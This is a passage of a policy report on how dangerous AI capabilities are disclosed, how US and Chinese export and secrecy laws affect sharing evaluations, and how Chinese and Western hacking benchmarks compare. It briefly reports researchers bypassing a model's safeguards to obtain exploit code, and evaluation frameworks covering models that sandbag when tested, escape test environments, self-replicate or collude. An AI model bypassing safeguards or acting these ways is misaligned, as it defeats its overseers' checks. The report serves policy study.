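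Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow after a patch. Publishing a fix now reveals the flaw almost at once, because attackers can use a language model to compare the old and new versions of the program.

Anthropic's announcement also shows a weakness in disclosure deadlines. When some serious flaws passed the company's own 90-day limit, it did not publish them and gave the maintainers another 30 days. A deadline pressures maintainers only if the finder is willing to publish, and a finder who thinks publication would hurt users has a reason to wait.

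Rediscovery is a problem for AI evaluators who want to share methods but withhold findings. Separating the two used to work partly because applying a public technique took scarce skill and a lot of time. If a model with good instructions can find a flaw in an afternoon, sharing them shortens the time that any flaw those instructions can uncover stays secret.

### Proposals for reporting capabilities

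Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for AI developers to tell one another about serious risks and the measures that reduce them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum now do some of this under their arrangement with one another. Two other proposals are more detailed and also involve people outside the companies.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a reporting system with three roles. *Finders* are the developers, outside testers and government institutes that discover a dangerous capability. They report it to a *coordinator*, preferably inside the US government, who sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to *defenders*, which could be agencies, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order and can screen customers' orders.

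In one of their hypothetical cases, a company notices partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the government's cyber defence agency, and the agency checks the result. Officials and the company then use the model to find and fix weaknesses before the public hears about the capability. Project Glasswing resembled this, except that Anthropic chose the defenders and announced the capability on the first day.

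The trigger for a report is harder to define than the roles. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a definition from a 2023 executive order, which covered serious help with weapons, powerful hacking, and evasion of human control. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Many of the experts thought such definitions were too vague. Companies may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they fear punishment for silence, or report nothing if they fear legal trouble from reporting.

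*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers how outside researchers report flaws they find in general-purpose AI systems. It proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The paper uses "flaws" to mean far more than dangerous capabilities, including ordinary failures such as leaks of private data.

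California's frontier AI act, SB 53, imposes a narrower duty. Since January 2026, it has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these summaries can arrive before any harm has happened.

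| | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software disclosure | Anyone who finds a flaw | The maker, then a coordinator if it doesn't respond | A flaw that an attacker could use |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Developers, outside testers, government institutes | A coordinator, preferably in government | A capability that seriously threatens security or public safety |
| Longpre and colleagues | Outside researchers and users | The developer and a coordination centre | Any harmful or unwanted behaviour in an AI system |
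| SB 53 | Developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, or a scheduled risk summary |

The scheme from Longpre and colleagues is closest to software vulnerability disclosure, because a company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards can usually fix it. O'Brien and colleagues have a harder task, because they want to warn of what a model can do when it works as designed.

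### A capability has no patch

The maker of a software product can remove a flaw from it, but a model's skill at finding such flaws is part of the general programming skill that its developer sells. Even if the developer withholds the model, others will probably build one as good. Most of those who need to act have no connection to the developer. One example is a hospital that has never used AI but runs old software.

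Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, so its developer can only delay the release. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its delay of GLM-5.3 to give trusted partners early access, and that it launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

An embargo on a software flaw ends naturally when users have the patch. A capability finding could be withheld until a fixed date, or until an open model has the same capability, but neither date depends much on whether defenders are ready. For biological weapons, defenders may need years to develop a vaccine or better screening.

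Supporters of capability disclosure reply that a developer can change the safeguards around a closed model, suspend suspicious customers, or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues also want to give defenders time, and don't expect anyone to patch the capability. They argue that defenders will have this time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

Mythos tests the second condition, since Anthropic gave up the first on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The two models were close at building exploits, with GLM-5.3 succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Restricting access therefore gave defenders 129 days, plus the time before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

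How much that time helped depended on who had it. Mozilla had engineers ready to fix hundreds of flaws. A volunteer whose queue of reports keeps growing gains little from an extra month, and 12% of reported open-source flaws had known patches, which suggests that many volunteers were in that position. More money and staff might have helped them more than a longer embargo. Anthropic started a $35 million fund for open-source security on 21 August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a week after GLM-5.3 appeared.

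Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims seldom learn what software an attacker used and attacks often come to light months later.

On balance, software vulnerability disclosure is a good model for findings about holes in safeguards, flaws an AI discovers in other people's software, and faults in evaluations, because in each case somebody can fix the problem. It is a weaker model for findings that only show a system can do something dangerous. The Mythos case suggests that, at least for hacking, announcing the capability while limiting access to the system can work better than hiding the capability.

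### When a flaw crosses a border

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the private report stays with people who want to fix the flaw. Governments are an exception, because their intelligence agencies use unfixed flaws to break into computers.

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They also may not share details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report an unpublished iPhone flaw to Apple, but can't discuss it with a university in London or send it to an American disclosure coordinator.

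The first well-known case came within three months. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation, as is customary, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool built into a huge number of programs. But in December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

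Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and said this probably reflected the first full year of the rules. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, traced how reports to the ministry can reach organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Together they make it plausible that the rules supply flaws to hackers. But Microsoft inferred the link largely from timing, and the route traced in *Sleight of Hand* doesn't prove that any particular attack used a reported flaw. Neither work settles whether Chinese researchers now tell foreign makers less than they used to.

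US agencies discover and acquire software flaws themselves, and the government doesn't generally make companies hand over the flaws they find in their own products. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board of officials from agencies including the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the CIA decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, policing or military use. The process's charter, which the White House published in November 2017, says that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, and requires the board to review once a year each flaw it keeps. It also allows agreements with foreign partners to limit what the government discloses.

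An unclassified report later revealed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered in earlier years but withheld until then. The report didn't say how many flaws the government was still withholding, so outsiders can't check the charter's claim about the vast majority.

These rules would cause trouble for a capability scheme between the United States and China that copied software disclosure. If an American laboratory privately reports a flaw to a Chinese software company, the company has two days to tell its government, and the flaw may still be unpatched when it does. Under the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose, a Chinese developer that reported a dangerous hacking ability to Washington would likewise be informing a government that might want to use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that Washington could warn other governments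 that a capability might affect, but their examples begin with trusted intelligence partners.

The two countries can still share the procedure. Chinese and American makers can both follow ISO/IEC 29147, the standard for vulnerability disclosure, and American export rules on intrusion software exempt such disclosure. The countries could agree on a common form for reporting capabilities, deadlines, and a way of committing to a result by hash without either side revealing a finding. Each government could also publish how many reports it had received and how many it was withholding, which is more than the American report on software flaws included.

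## Export controls and the exclusion for fundamental research

A shared form for reporting capabilities would contain little that either government needs to control. But export law covers technical information as well as goods, so it may apply when an American researcher sends a Chinese colleague something more detailed, such as the software that runs a test. The main American rules for items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

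### When sharing information counts as exporting

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the EAR treat "technology" as, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. An evaluation method can meet this definition. The answer key to a biology test, for example, may explain how to grow an export-controlled pathogen. A score of 60% on that test doesn't show anyone how to make or use anything, so it probably isn't technology. Export law therefore restricts methods more readily than findings, which is awkward for a government that wants to share its methods and withhold its findings.

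Under the deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor in California who shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student has exported it to China, unless the student is a permanent US resident.

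Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what. Most items that aren't on the control list can go to China without a licence, but almost anything subject to the EAR needs one if the recipient is on BIS's Entity List. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs its own evaluations of AI models, to the list. BIS also wrote a rule extending these controls to companies owned by listed companies, but has suspended it through 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

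BIS can also notify a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The control list no longer has an entry for AI models. The Biden administration created one for the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The rule that formally removed it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. A joint evaluation would hardly need that much,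 but the limit applies to the total a data centre supplies to such companies, so a third country that hosted a sealed test would have to check who else used the data centre.

### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take a great deal of scientific information out of the EAR altogether. The first, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software that anyone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is presenting it at an open conference. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers also counts, if the sender intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. (Some encryption software and computer files for making guns remain controlled even after publication.)

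SecureBio gives its virology questions only to people it approves, so the questions aren't published in this sense. Anything that evaluators share only within the Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks isn't either.

The second exclusion, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, applies before publication. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If they intend to publish what they produce and are free to do so, the EAR don't apply to it, and they can send an unpublished draft to Beijing. The exclusion doesn't cover what they received to do the work, as Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* points out, so a university that borrows a company's private test software can't use the exclusion to pass it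 on.

The State Department's rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), similarly exclude public information, including fundamental research at American universities.

### What a promise to withhold findings costs

Suppose a university and a Chinese institute agree to work together on test methods and to publish nothing about how particular models perform. Under section 734.8(c), research is fundamental only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". On a strict reading, this promise disqualifies the whole project, and the EAR then apply to its unpublished methods too.

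Other parts of the section support a narrower reading. Under paragraph (b), results count as intended for publication "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish them, which suggests looking at each result separately. A note adds that if researchers later decide to keep some technology or software restricted, that material becomes subject to the EAR, but the note doesn't mention the rest of the project. On this reading, the university could withhold a score and still share its testing code freely.

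University guidance follows the strict reading. The University of California tells its staff that research isn't fundamental if they accept restrictions on publishing scientific and technical information from the project, or if a sponsor may decide to withhold the results. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that accepting a sponsor's restrictions can destroy the exclusion and expose the researcher and the university to penalties. Compliance offices have good reason to be cautious, and their advice doesn't bind a court, but a researcher who prefers the narrower reading would be relying on a single phrase in paragraph (b) and a note.

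Researchers at a federal agency have more freedom, because their work still counts as intended for publication when it goes through the agency's own system for controlling releases. CAISI's staff could therefore probably withhold a model's scores without affecting whether their methods qualify for the exclusion. A university that accepts specific security controls on government-funded research can rely on the exclusion only after it has met those controls and is free to publish.

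Researchers can avoid most of the problem by publishing the method first, because section 734.7 then applies regardless of what they have promised about the findings. They can also agree to a time limit on the restrictions. The research counts as fundamental again once every restriction has expired, so a 12-month embargo on scores would only suspend the exclusion.

### Three items for a Chinese partner

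Suppose a US university wants to send a Chinese partner a published statistics guide, some unpublished elicitation code, and the scores of an unreleased model.

Because the guide is published, it isn't subject to the EAR, and the university can send it even to an institute on the Entity List. But if the partner works for military intelligence, a separate rule restricts what Americans may do to support that work, including helping the partner apply the guide.

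If the university intends to publish the code and has accepted no restriction on doing so, the exclusion applies and the university can send the code now. If it has promised to keep the model's scores secret, whether the exclusion covers the code depends on which reading of section 734.8 is right.

The university may not need a licence even if it loses the exclusion. Ordinary software for running benchmarks probably isn't on the control list, but code that helps a model build and deliver working exploits might be, under the control on intrusion software. Whether a licence is needed also depends on the partner. Sending either kind to the Beijing Academy would require one, but a Chinese university that isn't on any list could probably receive the ordinary software without one.

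The scores are probably not "technology" under export law, so other restrictions may matter more to the university. The developer will usually have required confidentiality, and the government may have classified the result. A transcript that contains a working exploit is more likely than a score to count as technology.

It is less clear whether a developer's right to suppress the scores would disqualify the research. A sponsor may review a paper to protect proprietary information it gave the researchers without affecting the exclusion. But the researchers produced these scores themselves, so a veto over them looks more like the kind of restriction the rule forbids. It is also uncertain whether the university could let its partner query the model to repeat the test, a question at the centre of a dispute in June 2026.

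### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

European law has a similar exclusion, which led to a court case over one of the H5N1 bird flu papers. The Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* in the United States would be an export under the European Union's dual-use rules, whose control list includes dangerous flu viruses and the technology for producing them. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, applied for a licence under protest, received it in April 2012, and then went to court to establish that it had not needed one.

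The EU rules exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain knowledge rather than to reach a practical goal. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the rules are meant to stop the spread of weapons, and it found that learning how the virus could become airborne was a practical goal. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in July 2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied. It held that Erasmus, which already had its licence, had no remaining interest in the case.

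The American exclusion, by contrast, depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, and it covers applied as well as basic research. Submitting a manuscript to a journal for open publication also counts as publishing it. Under the Haarlem court's approach, AI evaluators would struggle to qualify for an exclusion, because they usually test a model to help someone decide whether to release it, which is a practical goal. Even without the exclusion, they would need a licence only if their material were on the control list, as a detailed answer key about a listed pathogen might be.

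### The control on intrusion software

Computer security researchers had a similar dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of items whose export they will control. The United States and Russia belong to it, but China doesn't. In December 2013 the members extended the lists to cover software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

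The wording also fitted ordinary security work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product usually has to explain how to exploit it before the company will fix it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Security companies warned that they would need licences to share information with their own foreign staff. That September, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties.

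BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. American rules that took effect in 2022 include both exemptions.

The members kept the control but exempted some exchanges based on their purpose and who receives them. Governments could do the same for AI evaluation. The present exemption is too narrow for that, because it covers only sharing a flaw with people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. No one has that responsibility for a general method of getting a model to write exploits. The amendment also took four years, and the American rules took more than four years after that. By then, the AI models covered by a similar agreement would be obsolete.

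### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

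The order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for it. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to an export control expert, Commerce had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk but applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere.

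Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS had none. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. It also notes that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it. The same reasoning could apply to the model's replies, though Commerce might object that a rival can use them to train its own model.

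In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a different theory, that a model's dangerous answers are themselves technology if someone needs them to make or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory would cover transcripts from a hacking evaluation more easily than scores. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their answers, so it doesn't show that Commerce has adopted the theory. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

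The test result that prompted the order was mainly about safeguards. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but no ability that attackers lacked.

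Commerce gave a broader reason for the letter when BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties had already asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

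A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. The Amazon report therefore more likely prompted the order than any new measurement of the model's overall ability did, though outsiders can't confirm this without the government's evaluation.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious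 activity. Outsiders can't tell whether the test results or the promises mattered more to the decision.

The order didn't restrict evaluation methods, but it could have stopped foreign evaluators from working. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and under the letter Anthropic would have needed a licence before UK AISI could continue. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the administration's unpublished framework for advanced models prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The episode may also discourage companies from telling anyone about a bypass, since a single report led to a shutdown of more than two weeks.

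### China's export, data and secrecy laws

A Chinese institute that wanted to send something back would have to consider Chinese law. China's commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, and it covers technical cooperation as well as sales. The 2020 revision, best known for adding personalised recommendation algorithms while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, also added techniques for discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The catalogue might therefore cover a tool that gets models to find and exploit software flaws, though it doesn't obviously cover a statistics guide.

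China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use items, including technical data about them. It applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide a controlled item to foreigners, even inside China, much like the American deemed-export rule.

The Data Security Law of 2021 adds limits based on how sensitive the data is. Anyone sending "important data" abroad generally needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Rules from March 2024 exempt data produced through international academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. This exemption is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the fundamental research exclusion. Under the same rules, organisations need not apply for an assessment of data as important unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. The law also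 forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. CAISI is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces export law, so a cautious institute might ask permission before sharing data with it.

Evaluation scores are most likely to fall under China's Law on Guarding State Secrets. State secrets can include scientific and technological matters if disclosing them would harm national security or interests. A hacking score for an unreleased Chinese model could qualify, especially if the military had an interest in the model. The version in force since May 2024 also applies the mosaic theory by requiring government bodies to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined. It requires them to protect "work secrets" too, which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked.

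Chinese secrecy law therefore protects findings more directly than American export law does. But its categories are broad, and officials can interpret them after the fact. China's rules on software vulnerabilities further restrict anyone whose tests uncover unpublished flaws. An American partner can't assume that a Chinese scientist who declines to share a harmless method is hiding a result, because the scientist may not know whether sharing it is legal.

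### Engaging China without sharing technology

A government may reasonably want to share less than export law allows. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for avoiding technical cooperation where possible. Its historical example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, but officials decided against sharing it with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

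RAND sees the same problem in AI safety and, like Bucknall and colleagues, warns that a hacking test can also help a developer build a better hacking model. Even purely protective techniques might encourage China to use AI in military systems that are safer but still unreliable. RAND therefore prefers to discuss procedures for managing risk, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, and the experience of running a safety institute. Most of these subjects aren't technology under the EAR, so discussing them would raise few export questions.

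RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished elicitation methods, but not to avoid discussing methods that American and British institutes have already posted online.

RAND's distinction between technical and nontechnical subjects is also too broad for evaluation. A confidence interval is technical, but it reveals much less than a detailed discussion of which capabilities worry a government. Proposing a red line can hint at a withheld finding even though it involves no code, just as the agenda of a dialogue can. RAND's argument about timing is stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on nuclear locks partly because their experts already had a history of contact, while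 the lack of such a history impeded similar cooperation with China. Talks on less sensitive subjects could build those relationships before either country needs help with more sensitive ones.

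## How far Chinese and Western evaluation methods have converged

Chinese and Western testers have had little contact of this kind, but their methods already look alike. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published hacking scores for 18 Chinese, American and French models. It ran Stanford University's Cybench benchmark on Britain's Inspect software.

Chinese and Western evaluators now use mostly the same vocabulary and many of the same tests. They differ more in how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities, whether they leave its safeguards on during testing, and what the law requires them to test.

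### Red lines and yellow lines

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents, about two-thirds of them Chinese, in April 2024 and judged the overlap by discussion rather than with a formal measure of agreement. The result is a reasonable guide to what the two countries worried about then, but it provides little evidence of how either tests models.

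Evaluators' frameworks have since become more similar. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, NTI's partner in the working group on biological evaluations, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. It mainly covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and "harmful manipulation", and loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same risks and also uses the phrase "harmful manipulation". METR (2025) based a sample framework for developers mainly on the European code, and its stages of identifying, analysing and accepting risks closely resemble those in the Chinese framework.

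In the Chinese framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning. Evaluators place a model in a green, yellow or red zone by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it. OpenAI also uses early warnings, but it ties some of them to a score, such as 31% on the virology test, whereas the Chinese lines mostly describe outcomes and scenarios. Two governments could agree on the wording of a yellow line for biology and still disagree about whether a given model had crossed it.

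China's national framework covers a much wider range of risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, deals with everything from chatbots that invent facts to robots that injure people. It also lists foreign export controls as a risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An American evaluator would hardly call that a safety problem. But UK AISI could have written the passage on models that notice they are being tested and deliberately do worse, or that break out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

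The framework isn't mandatory, but a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Chinese companies have made promises much like those of their Western competitors. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the international pledges AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised with the help of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Neither set of pledges specified which tests a company had to run.

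### Forty hacking tasks

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covered hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI agents. It found that no model crossed a red line in any of these areas, and that none crossed the lower yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, it couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

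The hacking results include a security exam of 10,000 questions, CyberMetric, and the 40 challenges in Cybench. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | CyberMetric | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.0 | 22.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 90.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 88.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 0.0 |

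The models' exam scores differ little. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the questions correctly but solved none of the challenges. Turning on reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen3-32B slightly worse at the exam but more than tripled its score on Cybench, so a tester who left reasoning off would have badly underestimated the model.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 has the highest Cybench score in the report, but it solved only one more task than Claude, ten of 40 against nine. The laboratory ran each task once and gave no margins of error with the scores. The 95% Wilson interval is 14% to 40% for DeepSeek's score and 12% to 38% for Claude's, so the results don't show that a Chinese model was the best at hacking in mid-2025.

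The laboratory also limited each attempt to 30 messages, or about 15 rounds of taking an action and seeing the result, with three chances to submit an answer. The Network's agent exercise, whose first results came out the same month, allowed far more.

The laboratory gave models more generous conditions on GAIA, a general test of how well AI assistants use tools, than on its hacking tests. On GAIA, it allowed 75 messages and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The laboratory thus put less effort into finding out how dangerous the models were than how useful they were, which weakens its conclusion that no model had crossed the yellow line for hacking.

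The Chinese laboratory's second hacking test covered a whole attack, from scouting a network to building an exploit, and some scenarios required the model to evade defences. In this respect too, the Chinese design was ahead of The Last Ones, the British cyber range, which had no active defenders.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added more complex hacking scenarios and studied agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It covered five areas and left out biology and chemistry, perhaps because the subjects are sensitive or because the laboratory wanted to concentrate on agents. In the same month, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, proposed another set of frontier-risk tests. Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks how Chinese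 and Western models score on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Comparing scores across borders

GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is still the clearest case of both sides running the same test on the same model, and the scores from Z.ai and the Western governments were within three points of one another. On Cybench, only results for similar models can be compared. CAISI measured 46.9% for Claude Opus 4, about twice the 22.5% that Shanghai AI Laboratory measured for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day. CAISI measured 40% for DeepSeek V3.1, and the laboratory measured 25% for R1-0528, which was about three months older.

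Differences between the models explain part of each gap. The laboratory had also switched off Sonnet 4's reasoning, a change that made a large difference when applied to Qwen3-32B. The limit of 30 messages probably explains some of the rest, but measuring how much would require testing one model under both sets of conditions.

The two sides agree more closely about which tasks are hard. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, and in its designers' tests, unaided AI agents solved nothing that had taken people more than 11 minutes. Almost all the challenges that models solved in Shanghai also fell below that mark. The two exceptions had taken people 42 and 132 minutes, as one would expect from newer models. A benchmark can therefore rank tasks by difficulty consistently in both countries even when the scores aren't comparable.

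This table compares the main practices. The Western column combines several bodies, which don't all work in the same way.

| | Chinese bodies | Western bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Hacking, biology, chemistry, persuasion, loss of control; TC260 adds many more | Much the same; CAISI also measures censorship |
| Thresholds | Red and yellow lines, mostly described in words | Company thresholds, some with warning scores |
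| Benchmarks | Cybench, ExploitBench, Chinese security exams, private company tests | Cybench, ExploitBench, private tests and cyber ranges |
| Elicitation | One run of 30 messages per Cybench task in 2025 | Ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens in the Network's 2025 exercise |
| Safeguards | On for closed models in 2025; Concordia AI and Z.ai now advise testing open models without them | Off in UK AISI's main hacking tests |
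| Statistics | No margins of error on the Cybench scores | NIST and the Network ask for them; not every report has them |
| Outside testers | Third-party checks, regulators' spot checks, selected security firms | Government institutes and non-profits, mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Publication | Scores for named Chinese and American models | The same, but the US government withholds its pre-release tests of American models |

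Chinese advice has moved closest to Western practice on safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the closed models through their developers' ordinary services, so their safeguards were on. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommended a much harsher test for open-weight models. The developer would attack its own model before release, by fine-tuning it for misuse or editing its weights, to see how much a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. The paper cites OpenAI, which had done this for biology and hacking the year before.

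They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or recall it. The document contains no test results for GLM-5.3 or any other model, so it is evidence of what Z.ai thinks developers should do, but not that Z.ai does it.

### What Chinese developers disclose

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it gave an unusually specific account of a dangerous ability. The company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

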